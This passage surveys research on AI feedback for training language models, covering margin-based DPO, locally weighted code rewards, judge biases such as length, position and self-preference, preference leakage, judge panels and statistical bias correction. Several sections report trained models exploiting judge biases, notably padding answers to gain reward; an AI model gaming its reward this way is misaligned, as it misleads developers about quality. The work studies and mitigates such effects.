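Instead of adding criteria, a developer can record how much better one response is than another. Suppose a judge rates a complete bicarbonate answer 9 out of 10, a clumsily worded version 8, and the version without the warning 3. Ordinary preference pairs record only that the complete answer beat each of the others, so they don't distinguish a stylistic flaw from a dangerous omission.

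Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, keep the gap $m$ between the two ratings. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn it into a target probability $p$ and replace the usual loss with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the rewards that the model assigns to the two responses, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a gap in ratings counts. In DPO, $\Delta$ is $\beta[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the clumsy version gives a target of 62 per cent and the version without the warning a target of 95 per cent.

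Ordinary training sets the target to 100 per cent for every pair. The loss then always falls as $\Delta$ grows, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses, even when they are nearly equal in quality. With the softer target, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = \gamma m$ and rises if the gap grows further.

Kim and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary DPO on Google's Gemma-7B. They used GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback and, separately, people's votes on Reddit posts. GPT-4 scored the trained models' conversations out of 10.

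| Training | GPT-4 ratings | Human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO with margins | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Margins helped slightly with the AI ratings and much more with the votes, where ordinary DPO made the model worse. Votes are noisy and many of the pairs had similar scores, so ordinary DPO probably taught the model a lot of noise by treating every small difference as a certain preference. Using GPT-4's ratings with margins also improved the model's ability to recognise better responses, from 73.0 to 75.6 per cent on RewardBench.

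A margin signals to the training algorithm that the version without the warning is much worse, but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. The model still has to learn that from comparisons of many responses.

### Global scores with local critique

A judge that has read the whole response can often locate at least some of its faults. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both a whole-response score and the locations of faults to train a model that writes interactive web applications. The score determines whether training makes an application more or less likely, and the fault locations determine which parts of the code training changes most.

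Each request comes with a rubric of required behaviours, such as a panel opening after a click. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code without running it and lists the requirements the code fails. An application with serious syntax errors gets a reward of 0, and one that wouldn't run gets 0.1. Working applications get between 0.2 and 1, depending on how important each failed requirement is and how severe the failure is. For example, one missing core feature reduces the reward from 1 to 0.72.

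For each request, GRPO calculates the advantages of eight applications. Meanwhile, the judge quotes the code that it holds responsible for each failure, and a program finds related code, such as functions that use the same variables. The advantage is then multiplied by a weight for each token:

| Code | Application below average | Application at or above average |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for a failure | 3 | 1 |
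| Related to that code | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1.2 |

In a poor application, the faulty code gets three times the usual penalty. The weights never change the sign of the advantage, so training reinforces even the faulty code in a good application, only slightly less than the rest. By contrast, the method of Xie, Zheng and colleagues for factual claims can reinforce a well-supported fact in a poor response.

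Jin and colleagues trained several versions of Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, all starting from the same checkpoint, which had already been trained on example applications. For each version, they measured the share of applications that passed on MiniAppBench, averaged over eight runs.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Example applications only | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
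| Graded reward, same advantage for all tokens | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, faulty code always penalised | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, weights as above | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward added almost nothing, since it gives an application with one small fault the same score as one that fails to start. Giving partial credit added six points. Also using the located faults added another 8.25 points with the reward unchanged, which is fairly direct evidence for finer credit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the weights used to target those faults also give poor applications more influence on training than good ones. Applying the same weights to randomly chosen code would show how much of the gain depends on locating the faults correctly.

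Always penalising the faulty code scored 4.25 points lower, although it seems more natural. Jin and colleagues argue that the penalty may override the comparison between whole applications. Imperfect code in the better application may still be the best attempt so far at a difficult feature. The judge may also have blamed code that was mostly correct.

The score on a second benchmark, ArtifactsBench, also rose, from 71.71 to 76.19. However, the pass rate for tools, one of MiniAppBench's six categories, fell from 31.58 to 24.14 per cent.

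The whole-response score still has to cover omissions. When a feature is missing, there is no code to quote, and the judge is instructed not to blame an arbitrary place where the feature might have gone. If none of an application's faults has a location, all its tokens get a weight of 1. The scheme's largest penalty, for a missing core feature, therefore affects the model only through the comparison with applications that include that feature.

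## How do the feedback model's biases reach the trained model, and does granularity matter?

An AI judge's score can be wrong in two ways. Some of the error is random, too high for one response and too low for the next. The rest leans the same way whenever the judge meets a certain kind of response, such as a long or confident one. A simple model separates the two:

$$s = q + b + e$$

Here $s$ is the score, $q$ is the quality it should measure, $b$ is the bias, and $e$ is noise that averages zero. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a developer averages $n$ independent scores of the same response, the expected squared error is

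$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging more scores shrinks only the second term. Suppose an AI judge overrates confident answers by 0.5 on a ten-point scale, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 1.12 for one score, 0.51 for the average of 100, and 0.50 for the average of a million. If human raters are noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.5, but have no bias, the average of ten human ratings has a typical error of 0.47, which is lower than any number of AI scores can achieve.

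When a reward model is trained on a judge's ratings of thousands of responses, the judge's random errors mostly cancel out. But if the judge consistently overrates confident answers, the reward model learns to overrate them too.

The harmful biases are those that favour one response over another to the same prompt, and training can magnify them. The best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the judge overrates one by 0.1, the best policy produces it 2.7 times as often as the other, and if the judge overrates it by 0.3, 20 times as often. Training usually stops short of the best policy but moves towards it.

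### Which biases do judges have?

A judge that compares two responses may favour the one it reads first. Showing the pairs in random order turns this bias into noise. The trained model can't copy the bias, since it writes a single response and can't choose its place in a comparison. The bias still wastes labels, however. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. Under that rule, 47.1 per cent of the pairs were ties.

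To test other biases, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, changed one feature at a time in good answers to 50 questions and had six judges score the altered answers out of 10 using a detailed rubric. Padding lowered GPT-4o's average score only from 9.12 to 8.78. An irrelevant or incorrect appeal to authority, the test closest to confident style, lowered it to 3.94. Factual errors lowered GPT-4o's average to 4.00, GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. So these judges didn't reward length or appeals to authority for their own sake. The size of the drops is hard to interpret, though, because Gao and colleagues had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge scored at least 9.

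The factual errors were also a fairly easy test. GPT-4o planted them on purpose, so it probably had the correct information in most cases. A blind spot is an error that the judge itself treats as true, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a better idea of how common blind spots are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes were wrong verdicts of "contradiction". A fact-checker with that tendency would penalise claims that the evidence doesn't contradict.

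Some judges favour their own text. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma-4B overrated its own answers to medical questions by nearly 11 points, while Meta's Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models.

Yes-or-no verdicts can be biased too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's instructions. When most of the examples showed acceptance, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did, and nearly all the extra errors were wrong acceptances. Examples skewed equally towards rejection had almost no effect. Per-sentence feedback usually takes this yes-or-no form, so an unbalanced set of examples could lead the judge to accept many false sentences.

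### When ratings and choices contradict each other

How a developer asks for a judgement can affect its bias. Bansal and colleagues collected five responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated every response from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of responses. People did the same for a smaller set. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the direct comparison.

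| Result | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict both ways | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| A tie one way, a winner the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two methods therefore disagreed in 58 per cent of comparisons for the AI judge and 59.4 per cent for people. (The paper's introduction swaps these two totals.) Most of the disagreement involves ties, which are common when a judge gives a large share of responses a 5 or a 6, so much of it is too mild to call contradiction. But the agreement is also weak. The AI's ratings matched its choices 42 per cent of the time, and they would have matched about 38 per cent of the time even if the two were unrelated. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 38 per cent of cases for the AI and 34 per cent for people.

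The annotators' explanations suggest why. In one example, annotators who compared two responses chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while annotators who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense.

These differences carried over into a system's output. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9 to 45.1 per cent, while the rating-trained one raised it to only 39.2. When people rated responses separately, the two gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, so the advantage of training on choices disappeared.

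Newer judges have the same problem. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that separate scores and direct comparisons agreed 52.9 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-V3 and 60.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### What do trained models pick up?

Tests of judges show which biases a trained model could acquire, but researchers have to train a model and examine its outputs to find out which ones it does acquire.

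The evidence is clearest for length bias. *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions several times, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time, and tested each trained model on 1,000 HealthBench questions.

| Judge used in training | Score | Characters per answer | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
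| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

Training with any of the judges made the answers much longer. Most of the added length was unnecessary, although a longer medical answer can be better because it may cover more of the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty more than halved the answers' length without lowering the score. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b did worst partly because this test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. On a larger test that allowed 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322, well above the untrained model's 0.257.

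A judge that slightly penalises padding can still train a model to write at length. Gao and colleagues found the penalty when they padded answers that were already close to full marks. A model in training starts with incomplete answers, so adding material may satisfy another item on the rubric.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether judges favour models that learned from them. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of a small model to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score measures how much better a copy does when its own teacher is the judge. For example, the score would be 23.6 per cent if each teacher gave its own copy 61.8 per cent of the wins and the other teacher gave that copy 38.2 per cent.

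The table gives the scores for copies of Mistral-7B, with judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

| What the small model learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model that had imitated the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers by another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Answers by a model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |
| The judge's preferences, using DPO | 5.2% |
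| Four of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

Imitating a judge's text led to far more leakage than learning from its preferences, and only learning from preferences is AI feedback in the usual sense. The two versions also differed in other ways, including the data used beforehand, so the exact ratio between their leakage figures means little. The 5.2 per cent may not all be bias, because any model trained on a judge's preferences should score higher with that judge than with others.

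A small text classifier correctly identified a trained model's teacher 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their own students, so their bias towards those students did not depend on recognising them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

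The leakage score compares two judges, so a low score doesn't show that either one is fair. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B scored about zero as a pair, which could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same biases.

Preferences may transmit less of the feedback model's bias than text does, partly because models judge differently from how they write. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to write responses that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's high-score summaries differed from its low-score ones mostly in length, while people cared most about whether a summary kept the original's intent and level of formality. When the same models chose between finished responses, their priorities were much closer to people's. The best correlation with human priorities was 0.82 for judging and 0.29 for writing.

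Gao and colleagues trained on flawed text directly, with less clear results. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 50 high-scoring answers, either clean or with planted biases. A GPT-4o judge scored the clean version 8.86 and the biased version 8.46, but JudgeLM scored them 8.51 and 8.57. With 1,000 ordinary examples added, both judges scored the biased version slightly higher. The judges rated overall quality, so their scores can't show whether the model had picked up the planted features.

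### Does a narrower question help?

Asking whether a sentence is true leaves less room for taste than asking which answer is better. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematical ones, and more on writing and programming. Research on self-preference in rubrics similarly found comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

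Breaking a judgement into criteria doesn't remove the bias, however. Gemma-4B was already marking separate rubric items when it gave scores nearly 11 points too high. The same experiment found that judges were especially lenient with their own text on negative items, which ask whether a response has a particular fault. Marking false sentences also means looking for faults, so a model that checks its own answers sentence by sentence may be lenient in the same way.

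Narrow verdicts are easier to audit than overall preferences. Suppose a developer suspects that a judge favours sentences that sound confident. People could collect 500 false sentences with confident wording and 500 with cautious wording, then count how many of each the judge accepts. If it accepts 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, the gap is more than four times its standard error of 2.2 points. An audit of overall preferences would need a reliable human verdict on which response is better, and people often change such choices when asked again. Long and colleagues were able to have people check their table of objects in images because each entry was a plain question of fact.

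The advantage of narrower questions therefore depends on how the developer uses the verdicts, because some ways of combining them into a reward can amplify a small bias.

### Adding and averaging small errors

Suppose a judge overrates every sentence by 0.1. If the developer adds up the sentence scores, the total is 1.0 too high for a 10-sentence answer and 3.0 too high for a 30-sentence one. The model gains 2.0 in reward by writing the longer answer, even if the extra sentences are worth nothing.

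Random errors grow more slowly, because they partly cancel. If the noise in each sentence's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in the total is 1.6 for 10 sentences and 2.7 for 30. The noise is larger than the bias in the shorter answer but smaller in the longer one.

Dividing the total score by the number of sentences keeps the bias at 0.1 however long the answer is, but it rewards padding. If a true sentence scores +1 and a false one −1, an answer with one false sentence in 5 averages 0.6. Adding 15 true but pointless sentences raises the average to 0.9 without correcting the false one. The table compares these rules with one that counts only false sentences.

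| Answer | Sum | Sum with a bias of +0.1 | Average | Minus one per false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences, one false | 3 | 3.5 | 0.6 | −1 |
| The same, padded to 20 | 18 | 20 | 0.9 | −1 |
| The same 5, with the error corrected | 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One true sentence | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

A reader would want the third answer, but the sum gives the padded answer a much higher score, and the other two rules give the third answer the same score as a single true sentence. A separate completeness score, like the one Wu and colleagues used, is a judgement of the whole response and has its own biases. Length inflation has also appeared in training with token rewards, which apply to even smaller units.

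A developer can avoid totals by giving each sentence's score only to its own tokens. This removes the incentive to add sentences just to raise the total, but it also makes the judge's bias easier to learn. In the earlier example with five sentences about gases, a shared advantage adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 to each sentence's credit. With that noise, a bias of 0.1 towards confident sentences reaches twice its standard error only after 576 answers. Purely local credit removes this source of noise, so training can pick up the preference for confident wording sooner, along with the preference for true statements.

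Whether finer feedback passes on less bias overall is an open question, because nobody appears to have tested it directly. In a direct test, one judge with a bias of known size would label the same responses twice, once sentence by sentence and once as wholes. Researchers would then train the same starting model on each set of labels and measure how much of the bias each trained model acquired. Existing studies vary the judge, the criteria or the training method, but none varies only the size of the unit being labelled.

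### Correcting the labels with a trusted sample

Since extra AI labels can't remove a bias, a developer needs some other source of information about it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of preference pairs that have both an AI label and a trusted one. Their method, DB-DPO, changes the DPO loss to

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\text{AI}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[\ell_j(\text{AI}) - \ell_j(\text{trusted})\big]$$

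The first sum is the ordinary loss on a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels. The second sum covers the $n$ pairs with both AI and trusted labels. It estimates the bias as the change in loss when the AI label replaces the trusted one, and the method subtracts this estimate. The weights $w_j$ adjust for the two sets of responses, which may come from different models.

Under favourable conditions, one part of the remaining error shrinks as $N$ grows, and another is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is how often the AI and trusted labels disagree. To keep the second part equally small, a judge that disagrees 10 per cent of the time needs about a quarter as many trusted labels as one that disagrees 40 per cent of the time.

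Xia and colleagues gave the AI judge a different bias for each task. Its labels matched the trusted ones only 63 to 67 per cent of the time. By default, a fifth of the labels were trusted. The table shows win rates against a fixed comparison for each task.

| Task and planted bias | AI and trusted labels mixed | With the correction | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
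| Summaries, length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, the judge's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The gap of 7 to 10 points between the first and last columns shows that faulty labels affected the trained model, although random errors contributed as well as bias. The correction recovered between 29 and 55 per cent of that gap. The gain in dialogue is close to what chance could produce, and each result comes from a single trained model. Showing each pair in both orders would address position bias with fewer resources.

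No people labelled data for these comparisons. A sentiment classifier supplied the trusted labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, where it also scored the results in the table. When GPT-6 Luna scored those results instead, the correction still recovered 41 per cent of the gap for summaries and 31 per cent for dialogue. Human labels would be noisier, and the method would reproduce any bias in them.

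The same idea could apply to sentence verdicts, but small errors in the correction would also add up across sentences. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 0.5 per sentence. Checking 400 sentences would estimate the average bias to within about 0.025. Subtracting that estimate from each score in a 30-sentence response would reduce an error of 3.0 in the total to about 0.75. Reducing it to about 0.3 would take 2,500 checks.

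### Why a panel keeps the errors its members share

Another common remedy is to average several judges. Suppose judge $k$ has a bias of $c + d_k$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $d_k$ is particular to that one. The average of $K$ judges has a bias of

$$c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

If the individual parts are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks as the panel grows, but $c$ stays the same. A panel of nine judges that each overrate confident answers by 0.3 will also overrate them by 0.3.

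Kohli measured how much of the error is shared. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The nine judges described above had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79.

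The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap, even with access to the right answers. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member.

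*Judging the Judges*, from October 2026, found that a panel can still help in training if the developer uses the disagreements. A model trained on the average of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores reached 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. Removing the responses on which the two judges differed most, about 5 per cent of the total, by setting their advantage to zero raised the score to 0.347. The best version also gave extra weight to the judge whose rating was more certain. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, it reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

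Those gains may be partly due to chance. In a smaller test with the first pair of judges, the score was 0.314 with nothing removed, 0.273 with 2 per cent of responses removed, 0.330 with 5 per cent and 0.301 with 9 per cent. There is no obvious reason why removing 2 per cent would lower the score so much when removing 5 per cent raised it, so chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the improvement over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant across five runs.

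The rule also can't detect a bias that both judges share. If both overrate long answers, they agree, and those answers stay in the training data. The ensemble-trained model's answers evidently remained long, since a lighter form of fine-tuning made them substantially shorter but lowered its score by about three points. The researchers acknowledge that shared biases remain, and that the rule may discard cases where one judge correctly spotted a safety problem the other missed.

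### Retrained judges and outside evidence

Developers can also try to reduce the judge's bias, though telling it to be fair seems to do little. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models related to it than it wrongly favoured other models. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

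Yang and colleagues went further and trained a judge, FairJudge, on examples in which the order, length or format of the answers changed but the right verdict didn't. They also rewarded it for reaching the same verdict whether it rated answers or compared them directly. Training raised its agreement with human labels from 69.6 to 76.8 per cent, and its consistency between ratings and comparisons from 60.6 to 65.5 per cent. Leaving out the stage aimed at bias lowered agreement by only about one point, so most of the improvement in agreement came from the rest of the training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a similar approach, which adds misleading cues to preference pairs and rewards the judge for still choosing the better response. Such training can only target biases that someone has already identified. Yang and colleagues also didn't use their judge to train another language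 model, so their results don't show whether a model trained on its feedback would acquire less bias.

Correcting a judge's factual errors requires information from outside the judge. A table of atmospheric gases can correct an error about carbon dioxide, but a second judge that makes the same error can't. When the judge looks up evidence, it has to decide whether a source supports a claim instead of recalling whether the claim is true.

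That second task also has biases. It resembles the one Kohli set, in which the nine judges had individual error rates of 28 to 36 per cent on a set that included many items people disagreed about. VeriScore, the fact-checker that Amatya and colleagues audited, tended to reject good claims even when it had evidence to consult, so a model trained on its verdicts could learn to leave out true statements that are hard to look up.
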